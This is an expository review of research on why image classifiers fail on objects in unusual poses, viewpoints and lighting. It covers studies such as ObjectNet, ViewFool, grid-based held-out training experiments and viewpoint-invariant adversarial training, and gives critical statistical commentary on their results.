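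Different networks often failed on the same poses. AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently got wrong, but this is barely above AlexNet's error rate on random poses. A more informative comparison is with YOLOv3, an object detector (a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them) trained on a different image collection, MS COCO. On 13 of the objects, YOLOv3 was right on 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently got right, and on 24.5% of the poses it had confidently got wrong. This agreement could come from habits common to all photographers or from some poses being hard for any classifier.

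### Photographs taken to instruction

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) varied pose and viewpoint in real photographs. They paid 5,982 online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. Instructions on each worker's phone specified the room, one of 50 rotations of the object, and a camera angle from above, from the side or at 45°, all chosen at random. An outline on the screen showed how to align the object, and workers did so to within about 20°. The test set has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories. Because of the random choices, no category should be tied to a particular setting, whereas boats in web photographs are tied to water.

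Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 ObjectNet categories that ImageNet also contains. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on the same categories in ImageNet. ResNet-152, for example, classified 29% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly.

The new pictures also show different homes and different examples of each object, so the drop does not come from pose alone. Barbu and colleagues therefore measured ResNet-152's accuracy separately for each background, rotation and viewpoint. Within each object category, they ranked the conditions from best to worst, then averaged the accuracy at each rank over all categories. The gap between best and worst was about 20 points for rotation and 15 each for background and viewpoint. They reported that accuracy returned to nearly its ImageNet level when they kept only the better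 conditions, and concluded that the three factors explain much of the drop.

This breakdown overstates the effects, because ranking conditions by accuracy produces a gap even when the condition makes no difference. Each category has about 160 pictures, or about 53 for each of the three viewpoints. In a category with 29% accuracy, the best and worst of three such groups would differ by about 10 points on average by chance alone. For four backgrounds, with 40 pictures each, the difference would be about 15 points. Keeping only the conditions that turned out well overstates the effects for the same reason. The overall drop in accuracy does not depend on the ranking, but ObjectNet is weaker evidence than the breakdown suggests about how much of that drop is due to viewpoint.

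*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, criticizes the requirement that networks give one label to a whole scene, which often contained several things. A network that answers "keyboard" for a picture of a mug beside a keyboard is marked wrong, even though the keyboard is there. The paper argues for running classifiers on the part of the picture that contains the labelled object. Barbu and colleagues had described the objects as mostly centred and rarely hidden, but they gave workers no instructions about clutter. They also did not control lighting, which they left for a future version.

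### Searching for bad camera positions

Alcorn and colleagues needed a ready-made computer model of every object. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) instead builds the model from pictures, so it also works for real objects photographed from many sides.

They used a *neural radiance field*, a small neural network that stores the appearance of one object. Its input is a point in space and a viewing direction, and its output is a colour $c$ and a density $\tau$, which describes how strongly that point blocks light. To compute a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through the pixel, samples $N$ points along it and adds up their colours:

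$$\hat{C}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i\left(1-e^{-\tau_i\delta_i}\right)c_i,\qquad T_i=\exp\Big(-\sum_{j<i}\tau_j\delta_j\Big).$$

$\delta_i$ is the distance between neighbouring sample points. The bracket is the share of light that point $i$ blocks, and $T_i$ is the share that passes through everything in front of it. A point behind a solid surface therefore adds almost nothing to the pixel. Training compares the computed pixels with pictures from known camera positions and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. After training on about 100 pictures, the network can render the object from new camera positions.

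The search then looks for camera settings that mislead a classifier $f$. A setting $v$ has six numbers, three for rotating the camera and three for moving it. Write $R(v)$ for the rendered picture, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low score. ViewFool searches for a distribution $p$ over camera settings that solves

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[L(f(R(v)),y)\big]+\lambda H(p).$$

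The entropy $H(p)$ measures how spread out the distribution is, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without this term, the search would narrow to a single worst camera position. A person holding a camera could hardly match that position exactly, and the error there might depend on a small flaw in the rendering. A wider region of bad positions avoids both problems.

The program starts with a bell-shaped distribution and squeezes its values into a permitted range. In each of 100 rounds, it renders the object from 50 sampled positions, computes the loss for each, and moves and reshapes the distribution to make high-loss positions more likely. It needs the classifier's output but not its weights.

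Dong and colleagues first tried the method on 100 computer models of objects. The table gives the accuracy of the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

| Camera positions | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary views from above the ground | 80.7% | 79.3% |
| Random positions in the search range | 46.0% | 52.5% |
| Positions drawn from the distribution that the search found | 11.2% | 17.9% |
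| Centre of that distribution, neural rendering | 2% | 8% |
| Centre of that distribution, original object | 9% | 12% |

The networks were right about half the time at random positions, which are the best guide to average-case accuracy. The lower rows, which are worst-case results, show that nearly every object has a region of camera positions where the network usually fails, but they don't show how often a camera would be in that region.

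Dong and colleagues also drew 100 bad positions per object from the distributions they had found with ResNet-50, creating a test set of 10,000 pictures called ImageNet-V. They tested 40 classifiers on it. Most were right on 70 to 80% of ordinary views, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large vision transformer that had learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The search had selected views that ResNet-50 gets wrong, so these scores are lower than they would be on a fair sample of unusual views. The other networks could still have had different weak spots, but they largely shared ResNet-50's.

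### Networks trained on larger collections

If missing views cause the errors, networks trained on more photographs should do better. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks trained on between 1 million and 3.6 billion pictures. They rendered 17 objects, each on three backgrounds, and rotated them around one axis at a time in steps of 2°. Accuracy was on average 29.5 points lower when the objects were more than 10° from upright than when they were within 10°. The drop ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 points.

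Networks trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs did worst, and most networks with larger training sets did better. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which learned from 300 million pictures, had the smallest drop. This fits the dataset bias explanation, but the networks differed in more than training set size. EfficientNet-B7 learned from the same 300 million pictures by the same method, but it has 66 million weights to L2's 480 million, and it did only about as well as many networks trained on far fewer pictures. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did not beat the best Noisy Student network. Abbas and Deny note that Noisy Student's training rotated and distorted its pictures, while SWAG's only cropped and flipped them.

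The networks did even worse when several things changed at once. Turning an object around all three axes lowered accuracy by a further 6 to 16.5 points. When Abbas and Deny also made the object smaller, accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 points below its level for usual poses. For most networks, multiplying the accuracy on rotated objects by the accuracy on small ones predicted the accuracy on objects that were both. For example, a network that is right on 60% of rotated objects and 50% of small ones should be right on about 30% of small, rotated objects. This may help explain why Alcorn and colleagues, who varied rotation and distance together, found such low accuracy.

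### Difficulty, backgrounds and rendering flaws

In all these tests, the networks made more errors on poses that people rarely photograph. But these views often also give little information about what the object is. For example, a bus seen from directly below looks much like a truck.

Abbas and Deny also rotated each object within the image plane, which makes its orientation unusual without hiding any part of it. Most networks did only slightly better on these pictures than on objects turned in depth, so hidden parts cannot account for most of their errors. Hidden parts matter more for the best networks, which coped well with rotation in the plane but still had trouble with rotation in depth. All the networks did worst when an object was turned in depth by about 90°, not when it was upside down. An upside-down truck is presumably about as rare in photographs as one standing on its nose, but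 its whole side can still be visible.

A person would also make some of the errors, such as when the best network mistook a hammerhead shark for another kind of shark in poses that hid its head. Other errors were less understandable, such as mistaking a cannon for a harp or a tank for a shield. Abbas and Deny judged the errors by eye and did not measure how well people do on the same pictures.

*Objaverse* (2022), a large collection of object models, includes a test of how pose affects accuracy. It renders each object from 12 random orientations and compares the share of pictures that a network gets right with the share of objects that it gets right at least once. The second figure, meant to represent accuracy in the usual pose, was much higher, but this would happen even if pose made no difference. A network that is right on a random 20% of pictures would recognize 93% of objects in at least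 one of 12 attempts. Abbas and Deny avoided this problem by comparing upright and rotated pictures of the same object.

#### Comparisons with people

Human accuracy is another check on difficulty, because a picture must contain enough information if most people can name the object in it. In preliminary results, seven people reached about 95% on ObjectNet. But they were asked which objects were present in the scene, which is easier than guessing the single label counted as correct. The pictures they consistently got wrong showed unusual examples of a category or views with almost no identifying information.

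The choice of pictures can also bias such a comparison against the networks. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), half the rotated pictures were ones that the network EfficientNet had got wrong, so the experimenters compared people and networks separately on the other half. They used objects with a clear upright position and showed each one upright and rotated, without a background, so that only rotation could cause a difference.

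Rotated objects are harder for people too, even when they recognize them correctly. Abbas and Deny cite a 1985 experiment by Jolicoeur in which people took longer to name everyday objects the further the objects were turned from upright. The networks in these tests make a single pass through their layers and take the same time on every picture. Abbas and Deny suggest that the brain may process difficult poses repeatedly. Barbu and colleagues raised the possibility that people would do no better than networks if they saw the pictures only briefly. If so, the gap between people and networks would reflect differences in processing time as well as in experience with unusual views.

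#### Backgrounds

An object in an unusual pose can also clash with its background. Alcorn and colleagues used a plain grey background matching ImageNet's average colour, and Dong and colleagues used white for ImageNet-V. Abbas and Deny measured the effect by showing each object against two natural backgrounds and a grey one. Their best networks were more accurate without the natural backgrounds, which suggests that an upright scene behind a tipped object had misled them. Weaker networks lost accuracy when only the background was rotated, so the upright background had been helping them. But backgrounds cannot be the main cause of the failures, because the large drops in accuracy under combined rotation and shrinking all occurred on plain grey.

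#### Rendering flaws

Networks might also fail on renders because they do not look like photographs. Alcorn and colleagues matched 56 renders to photographs of the same objects in the same poses, and Inception-v3 gave both pictures the same label in 71% of the pairs. They also filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from strange angles and found confident misclassifications in the videos. These examples show that such errors happen with real cameras, but they do not measure how often.

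Round objects are a better control. When Alcorn and colleagues repeated their random test with three footballs, the network was wrong only 4 to 5% of the time. The renderer and the range of distances were unchanged, so neither alone can produce a 97% error rate. A volleyball and a table tennis ball had error rates of nearly 50%, but many of the wrong answers were reasonable, such as "golf ball". A football looks much the same from every side, so none of its views are unfamiliar or uninformative.

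Dong and colleagues got a similar result with real objects. They photographed eight objects with a phone, used ViewFool to find a bad camera position for each, and filmed the object from around that position. ResNet-50 mislabelled between 81% and 100% of the video frames for seven of them, including a shoe, a keyboard and a pineapple. It labelled every frame of the eighth, an orange, correctly. In the tests on computer models, rendering flaws had a small effect. At the worst position, ResNet-50 mislabelled 98% of the neural renderings and 91% of the pictures of the original objects.

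Accuracy drops much less for less extreme views. Abbas and Deny also tested the 38 networks on CO3D, a collection of videos that workers filmed while walking around ordinary objects. Across 10 categories, the networks were on average 5.2 points less accurate on frames from these videos than on ImageNetV2, a newer set of ordinary web photographs. Four networks with very large training sets did almost equally well on both. Most of the objects were presumably upright, so the videos show them as someone walking through a room would see them. The drops of 30 points or more came from objects that were tipped over, upside down or very small.

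### Changes of lighting

Alcorn and colleagues tested three light levels that differed only in brightness, with white light shining straight down. For the median object, the largest difference in accuracy between two levels was 2.29 percentage points. They concluded that the network does badly in any light. But its median accuracy was only 3.09%, so it could hardly fall further, and a difference of 2.29 points is large by comparison. The test doesn't show whether a change of light would make the network fail on an upright bus.

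To compare the network's wrong answers, Alcorn and colleagues listed the 50 most frequent labels for each object at each of three light levels. For the median object, 47% of all the labels on the three lists appeared on every list. Pose therefore strongly influenced which label the network chose, but light also changed many of the answers.

Testing the effect of lighting alone requires keeping the object and camera fixed. In 2018, Liu and colleagues searched for lighting that increases a classifier's error. They used a *differentiable renderer*, a program that also calculates how each pixel would change if the light changed slightly. A second calculation finds how the classifier's error would change with each pixel. Multiplying the two results shows which change in lighting would increase the error, and the search takes a small step in that direction and repeats. According to Alcorn and colleagues,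 the work altered both the lighting and the object's shape, but the shape changes were tiny. Like ViewFool, this kind of search finds settings that increase error but does not measure how common they are.

*When Lighting Deceives* (2025) applies a similar search to photographs, using a model that reconstructs a scene's lighting and can render the scene in new light. The search adjusts that model's internal settings rather than changing pixels directly, which should keep the lighting physically plausible. In the paper's examples, the relit pictures mislead OpenCLIP, the network trained on image-caption pairs. But as with the rendering problem, if the relighting model accidentally distorts an object, the classifier may be reacting to the distortion. Matching photographs taken under real lamps would be the natural control.

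Brightness is only one part of lighting. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a set of tests for models that control robots, separately varies the light's colour, its direction, the strength of highlights, and whether objects cast shadows. Varying these separately would be useful for testing classifiers too, because the dataset bias explanation predicts different results for each. For example, photographs taken in dim or evening light are common on the web, while photographs of objects under pure red light are rare.

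Training on pictures with artificially changed lighting helps, but *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) reports that networks trained this way are still less robust to lighting changes than people are.

### Vision-language models since 2025

The viewpoint tests above used networks from 2012 to 2022, so their scores do not describe current systems. Many newer systems are vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. *Towards Cross-View Point Correspondence in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports several such models' results on spatial questions, including a category about perspective.

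| Model | All questions | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.0% | 59.1% |

Perspective was the weakest of the five categories for three of these four models. But spatial reasoning and object recognition are different skills. A model may recognize a chair from below and still fail to work out how a room looks from the other side, so these scores do not show whether the older failures persist. Researchers could test this with Abbas and Deny's design by asking the newer models to name the same object upright and rotated.

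## Experiments that remove or add views in the training set

Tests of pretrained networks vary the test images, but the training set is fixed and largely unknown. Other experiments train two networks of the same design on the same number of images, leaving certain views out of one training set, and then test both networks on the same pictures of those views. Any difficult pictures or rendering flaws affect both networks alike, so a difference in accuracy must come from the training views or from chance.

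The difference between the two accuracies also shows how much of the error is due to the missing views. If a network gets 40% of the pictures wrong without training on those views and 15% wrong after training on them, the missing views account for 25 percentage points of the error, and the other 15 must have another cause.

### Withheld combinations of category and viewpoint

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) removed views from the training sets of convolutional networks (CNNs). They arranged each dataset as a grid, with a row for every category and a column for every viewpoint. They held out one cell from each row and column for testing. They built several training sets from the other cells. Some covered more cells than others, but all had the same number of images, and every category and viewpoint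 appeared equally often.

A grid of three cars and three angles shows how this works. Suppose that each training set has 600 images.

| | Front | Diagonal | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird | test | A | B |
| Lancer | B | test | A |
| Jeep | A | B | test |

The narrow training set has 200 images from each cell marked A, and the wide one has 100 from each cell marked A or B. Both networks must then identify the Thunderbird from the front, the Lancer from the diagonal and the Jeep from the side.

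In the narrow set, every side view shows a Lancer. A network could classify all its training images correctly from the angle alone, and would then label the Jeep in the test a Lancer. In the wide set, a side view no longer identifies the car, but it still rules out the Jeep, because no side view shows one. The design therefore combines two of the shortfalls that Torralba and Efros described, because one view is absent and the other views are tied to particular categories. In a larger grid, the angle is a weaker clue. If a training set covers five of the six categories at each angle, the angle rules out only one.

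Madan and colleagues used four main datasets:

| Dataset | Pictures | Grid | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLab-2M | Photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable | 6 categories × 6 angles | 70,000 |
| Biased-Cars | Rendered street scenes with varied light, backgrounds and obstructions | 5 car models × 5 ranges of 18° | 3,400 |
| MNIST-Position | Handwritten digits in different places | 9 digits × 9 places | 54,000 |
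| MNIST-Scale | Handwritten digits of different sizes | 9 digits × 9 sizes | 54,000 |

They chose these totals by adding images until accuracy on the withheld cells stopped rising, so more images of the same combinations would probably not have helped. They also trained every network from scratch, so none had already learned views from web photographs.

On all four datasets, accuracy on the withheld cells rose substantially as the training set covered more of the grid, even though the total number of images stayed the same. Accuracy on new images from the trained cells fell somewhat. In Biased-Cars, for example, going from 10 cells to 20 cuts the number of images per cell from 340 to 170. The dataset bias explanation predicts the improvement on withheld cells, and extra images can't have caused it because the total was fixed.

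The networks had to identify both the category and the viewpoint, and each published score is the geometric mean of the two accuracies (the square root of their product). A network that identified 81% of categories and 49% of viewpoints correctly would score 63%. Accuracy on each task alone did not always rise steadily, which Madan and colleagues attribute to the random choice of cells.

As the grid fills up, a withheld cell is also more likely to have a trained neighbour at a similar angle. Madan and colleagues tested whether this explained the improvement by starting with the cells closest in angle to the withheld ones, then adding increasingly distant cells. Accuracy still rose, so the presence of similar views cannot be the whole reason. The distant cells may have helped the networks learn how a car's appearance changes with angle, or they may have made angle a less useful clue to the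 category.

Another of their tests avoids most of this ambiguity. They trained networks on cars seen between the front and the side, then tested them on views between the side and the back. No car had appeared at those angles in training, so the angle did not rule out any car. Accuracy again rose with the number of combinations in the training set.

### What the network's design contributes

Madan and colleagues also compared two designs for predicting category and viewpoint. A *shared* network uses the same convolutional layers for both tasks and splits only near the output, while a *separate* design trains one network for each task. The shared network did equally well or slightly better on new images from trained cells, but the separate networks did much better on withheld cells, with all five network types tested.

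Shrunken separate networks still clearly outperformed an enlarged shared network with eight times as many units, where a unit is an element of a layer that responds to some pattern in the image. The result therefore can't be explained by two networks having more units than one. Since the training images were identical, the error on missing views depends on the network's design as well as on the dataset.

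Pooling had a similar effect. In MNIST-Position, removing the final pooling step from a ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy at naming digits in withheld positions to the baseline. Pooling makes a network's responses depend less on position, which helps it recognize a 4 in the corner after training on a 4 in the centre, but pooling did not make the networks worse at naming the position. Ordinary networks have no comparable step for objects rotated in depth, so leaving an angle out of the training set may reduce accuracy more than leaving out a position.

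To explain why some networks coped better, Madan and colleagues measured how individual units responded. A unit is *selective* if it responds more to one category than to the others, and *invariant* if its response to that category stays the same at every viewpoint. For each unit, they averaged the responses in every cell of the grid and scaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. The preferred category is the row with the highest total. With $\hat a$ for the average in that row and $\bar a$ for the average in the other rows, the selectivity $S$ and invariance $I$ are

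$$S=\frac{\hat a-\bar a}{\hat a+\bar a},\qquad I=1-(a_{\max}-a_{\min}),$$

where $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest values in the preferred row. The *specialization score* of a category unit is $\sqrt{SI}$.

Suppose a unit's averages for the Thunderbird are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 at the three angles, and its average for the other cars is 0.1. Then its selectivity $S$, invariance $I$ and specialization score are all 0.8. The unit would probably still respond to a Thunderbird from a new angle. A unit that responds only to the Thunderbird's front has a selectivity of 1 but an invariance of 0, so its specialization score is 0.

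Specialization scores rose as the training set covered more of the grid, and they were higher in separate networks than in shared ones. A unit in a shared network may have to preserve the angle for one task and ignore it for the other. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. More varied training could raise both the specialization scores and the accuracy without one causing the other.

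### New orientations of known objects

A grid with five or six columns shows only roughly which missing views cause trouble. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) measured accuracy across the full range of orientations. They trained networks to tell apart 50 objects of one kind, such as aeroplanes. The training images showed between 10 and 40 of the objects from every side and the rest only in a narrow band of orientations. They then tested whether the networks could identify the partially seen objects in all the other orientations.

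Each training set had 200,000 images, 4,000 per object. The rendering program kept the lighting fixed and the object centred, so only orientation varied. Four network designs, including a vision transformer, gave similar results.

Performance on the partially seen objects varied sharply with orientation. The networks could often recognize an object after a small turn from a trained orientation, or after a larger in-plane rotation, which is equivalent to rotating the picture. They sometimes recognized an object when its outline matched one seen in training, such as an aeroplane from behind after training on the front. For the remaining orientations, average accuracy was at or below the 2% expected from guessing.

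Accuracy below chance makes sense if the networks used orientation as a clue. The training images showed only other objects in the missing orientations, so a network can learn to answer with one of those objects.

Cooper and colleagues described the pattern with a formula. Any two orientations are related by one rotation, through an angle $\phi$ around an axis $e$. Let $c$ be the direction of the camera and let $s$ run over the trained orientations. Two parts of the formula are

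$$A=\max_s\left(1-\frac{\phi_s}{\pi}\right),\qquad E=\max_s|c\cdot e_s|.$$

$A$ is close to 1 after a small rotation from some trained orientation. $E$ is 1 if the rotation is in-plane, meaning around the camera's line of sight. If the only trained orientation is upright and the aeroplane turns by 90° in the picture, $A$ is 0.5 and $E$ is 1. Two more terms are calculated in the same way for matching outlines. The combined formula correlated with the measured accuracy at more than 0.8 in every experiment. Cooper and colleagues fitted its twelve adjustable values to the measurements, so part of this agreement comes from the fitting.

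Increasing the number of fully seen objects improved recognition of the partially seen ones, even though the total number of images stayed the same. But nearly all the improvement was for in-plane orientations. Training first on ImageNet did not meaningfully change this pattern, and halving the number of training images gave consistent results. Adding randomly rotated copies of the images put the in-plane orientations inside the training distribution and led to high accuracy on them, but rotating an image cannot show an object's hidden side.

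This experiment is strong evidence for the dataset bias explanation because it controls for the difficulty of the views. The networks reached 100% accuracy on new images of the fully seen objects in every orientation. The fully seen objects were chosen at random for each repetition, so the partially seen aeroplanes were not inherently harder to identify, and their unfamiliar views evidently contained enough information to identify them. Accuracy was 100% when training included a view and about 2% when it did not, so almost all the error was due to the missing view.

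Cooper and colleagues suggest that rotating an object in depth causes more trouble because some parts hide others. They also found units that responded to features shared by several objects, such as a similar wing. A unit that becomes invariant to orientation through training on one aeroplane can help the network recognise another with the same feature. In line with this, networks with higher average unit invariance for fully seen objects also had higher average invariance for partially seen ones.

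The training images don't require this transfer, because they perfectly fit both a rule that every aeroplane keeps its name when it turns and a rule that covers only the aeroplanes seen from every angle. In mathematics, a *symmetry* is a change that leaves the relevant property intact. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) analyses how networks learn symmetries, using kernels, which are functions that measure the similarity of two inputs.

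Training on many views of objects in some categories is also of limited help with other categories. *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks trained on several views of each object. They matched human judgements of shape for new objects from familiar categories, but not for objects from categories left out of training (cars, planes or chairs).

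### Withheld lighting

Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, applied the grid design to lighting as well as viewpoint. They used a robotic arm to photograph five objects in five controlled lighting conditions. In each experiment, they trained on 800 photographs and withheld some combinations of object and lighting. They also withheld positions in a dataset of digits and orientations in datasets of toy vehicles and rendered cars.

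A ResNet-18 correctly classified more than 80% of new images from combinations it was trained on in almost every case. The table shows how much lower its accuracy was on combinations withheld from training.

| Share of combinations in training | Drop on withheld combinations |
|---|---|
| 20–40% | 20–70 points |
| 44–60% | 10–50 points |
| 80–90% | More than 10 points for rendered cars and for lighting |

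The paper gives two ranges for the drop in the top row. The range in a figure caption is 40 to almost 80 points, but the conclusion is the same with either one.

The drop of more than 10 points for lighting occurred when each object was missing only one of the five lights on average. The network had seen other objects in the missing light, but it still recognized the cup less well in a light in which the cup had not appeared. As in the grid of cars, part of this drop may come from the network using the light as a clue. The object set is also very small, and a network trained on 800 photographs may have learned less about light in general than one trained on millions.

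#### Changing the training without adding views

Sakai and colleagues then tried to improve accuracy on withheld combinations without adding any. They tested three changes to training:

- Late stopping: continue for up to 1,000 passes through the training set. Accuracy on trained combinations had levelled off within 100.
- Tuned batch normalization: change how quickly the network updates the running averages that it uses to rescale values between layers.
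- Invariance loss: penalize the network when two pictures of the same category produce different responses in a late layer.

If $g(x)$ stands for the responses of that layer to a picture $x$, and $x'$ is another training picture of the same category, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert_2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty is zero if the cup produces the same responses in both pictures, whatever the light.

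Late stopping gave the largest improvement, 22.2 points, when the training set included most combinations. The invariance loss raised accuracy on withheld combinations in 11 of 12 cases (four datasets at three levels of coverage), and the other two changes each did so in 9. Using all three together was worse than ordinary training in 7 cases.

These improvements mean that some of the error on missing views depends on how long the network trains and by what rule. They may be hard to reproduce in practice, because Sakai and colleagues chose the settings that did best on withheld combinations in a preliminary trial. Someone without pictures of the missing views cannot do this.

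The invariance loss also tests Madan and colleagues' account, because it directly changes how the units respond. One of the three changes raised the score for selective and invariant units in 26 cases, and accuracy on withheld combinations improved in 23 of them. Accuracy also improved in 6 of the 10 cases where the score did not rise. This fits the account, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. The 6 improvements also suggest that networks can cope with missing views in ways that don't rely on selective and invariant units, unless the score measures those units poorly.

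### Training on the viewpoints that cause errors

Other experiments add views to the training set. ViewFool's search finds camera positions where a classifier fails, and images from these positions can be used for training. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a method called viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT). *Adversarial training* means searching for inputs that a network gets wrong and training the network on them.

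With $W$ for the classifier's weights, $R_i(v)$ for a rendering of object $i$ with camera setting $v$, and $y_i$ for its label, VIAT looks for

$$\min_W\sum_i\max_{p_i}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}L\big(f_W(R_i(v)),y_i\big)+\lambda H(p_i)\Big].$$

The inner part is ViewFool's search, run for each object with the same loss $L$ and entropy $H$. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at those settings. In practice, training goes through these steps:

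1. Train a classifier in the usual way on ImageNet photographs from 100 categories.
2. Build a neural radiance field for each of 900 computer-made objects, nine per category.
3. Search for bad camera settings for every object. ViewFool's single bell-shaped distribution covers only one region of failures, so VIAT combines 15 of them. Ruan and colleagues call this search GMVFool.
4. Draw camera settings from these distributions and render the objects. Half the time, use the distribution of another object in the same category, because sofas, for example, tend to cause errors at similar angles.
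5. Train the classifier on the renderings together with ordinary photographs, in a ratio of 1 to 32.
6. Update the distribution for one object in each category, then return to step 4. Updating all the objects each time would take too long.

Ruan and colleagues repeated this for 60 rounds, then tested the classifiers on 100 objects kept out of training, one per category. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on renderings from ordinary or random angles. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs and on renderings from the camera settings GMVFool found.

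| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, bad views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, bad views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| With renderings from ordinary angles | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| With renderings from random angles | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| With VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

VIAT raised each network's score by about 50 points and hardly affected accuracy on photographs. The test objects were new, so the networks cannot have improved just by memorizing objects. Ruan and colleagues report that Alcorn's team had also tried adversarial training on strange poses, but that this mainly helped with objects from the training set.

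Training on random renderings already shows a network objects from all sides, yet accuracy on bad views rose by another 26 points for ResNet-50 and 16 for ViT-B/16 when VIAT concentrated on difficult angles. Engstrom and colleagues had found the same for rotations and shifts within the image. Errors on a kind of view can therefore persist even when the training set includes it, if such views are too rare or the network needs more practice on them.

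Ruan and colleagues also created ImageNet-V+, a set of nearly 100,000 renderings at bad camera settings. The ViT-B/16 trained with VIAT classified 75.5% of them correctly, compared with 29.4% for the best of 40 classifiers trained in other ways. This comparison probably overstates VIAT's advantage, because the 1,000 objects in the test set belong to the same 100 categories as the 900 training objects and apparently come from the same collection.

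#### Real objects and photographs

The improvements were much smaller on other test sets. The table compares three ResNet-50 models: one trained only on photographs, one trained on random renderings, and one trained with VIAT.

| Test set | Photographs only | Random renderings | VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V (bad views of rendered objects) | 28.2% | 32.8% | 39.0% |
| MIRO (objects from many sides) | 57.4% | 58.8% | 65.9% |
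| CO3D (videos of ordinary objects) | 64.7% | 64.9% | 66.0% |
| ObjectNet (household objects in random poses) | 35.9% | 36.0% | 37.4% |

On ObjectNet, the network still misclassified nearly 63% of the photographs after VIAT, compared with 64% before. On videos of real objects, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 86.9% for cameras, but only from 76.3% to 76.7% for shoes.

The gain on ObjectNet was smaller than one might expect if missing views caused most of the errors. But the 900 computer-made objects provide only nine examples per category, and they do not look quite like photographs. ObjectNet's pictures also contain clutter and unfamiliar rooms, which VIAT does not address. The small gain shows that these renderings did not solve the problem, but not how much thousands of real photographs from unusual angles would help.

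### How much error missing views account for

The results on bad views give a rough breakdown of the error. ResNet-50 trained only on photographs misclassified 91% of these views. Adding renderings from ordinary angles removed 10 points, presumably because the network became familiar with rendered objects, so this part of the error had little to do with unusual viewpoints. Renderings from random angles removed another 14 points, and concentrating on bad angles removed another 26, leaving 40. For ViT-B/16, the initial error of 71% divides into 17, 21, 16 and 17 points in the same order.

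If we count only the benefit of training on random angles, missing viewpoints account for about 14 of ResNet-50's 91 points and 21 of ViT-B/16's 71. Adding the benefit of training on bad angles raises these figures to 40 and 37. These larger figures are upper estimates, because concentrating on bad angles would help even if the training set already contained them. By either estimate, missing viewpoints explain a substantial part of the error but not all of it.

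The remaining 40 and 17 points are also larger than the networks' ordinary error rates on ImageNet photographs, which after VIAT were 14% for ResNet-50 and 7% for ViT-B/16. But the 40 and 17 points are worst-case results, and the remaining error at random camera positions should be smaller. Some of the views may also contain too little information for anyone to name the object.

In Cooper's experiment, by contrast, adding the missing views removed nearly all the error. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Cooper's networks had to recognize objects they had seen in training, with thousands of images of each, and only the orientation changed. VIAT's task was harder because the networks had to recognize new objects after training on nine rendered examples per category, and the camera could also move closer or to the side. Some of VIAT's remaining error could come from too few objects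 or too few combinations of camera settings, even where the training set covers every angle.

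## Training and testing on the same distribution of cameras and lights

VIAT mixed its renderings with web photographs, so most of its training distribution was still unknown. Spandan Madan, Tomotake Sasaki, Hanspeter Pfister, Tzu-Mao Li and Xavier Boix instead fixed the distribution in advance. Their program drew the camera and light settings of every training image from stated ranges, then drew the test settings by the same rules. The shift gap is therefore zero, and every mistake is an in-distribution error.

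Madan, Sasaki and colleagues wrote three versions of their paper, which make different arguments from the same central experiment. The 2021 version, *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting*, argues that neither dataset bias nor a lack of shift invariance can explain why networks fail under small changes. The 2023 version, retitled *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, presents the errors as evidence for a theory of adversarial examples, which holds that most images lie close to a true boundary between categories. The 2025 version, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, again argues against dataset bias as the explanation and adds results on CO3D, the collection of object videos. Its abstract no longer mentions shift invariance.

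The 2021 and 2023 versions report identical accuracies on the rendered images, so new accuracy results did not prompt the change of argument. However, the share of correctly classified images for which a search over light settings found a nearby error rose from 33% in the 2021 version to 42% in the later versions.

### Why photographs would not do

Nobody can write down the distribution of web photographs. Madan and colleagues add that studying errors in one region of a distribution, such as chairs seen from below in red light, requires drawing new images from that region. A fixed collection of photographs may contain no such images.

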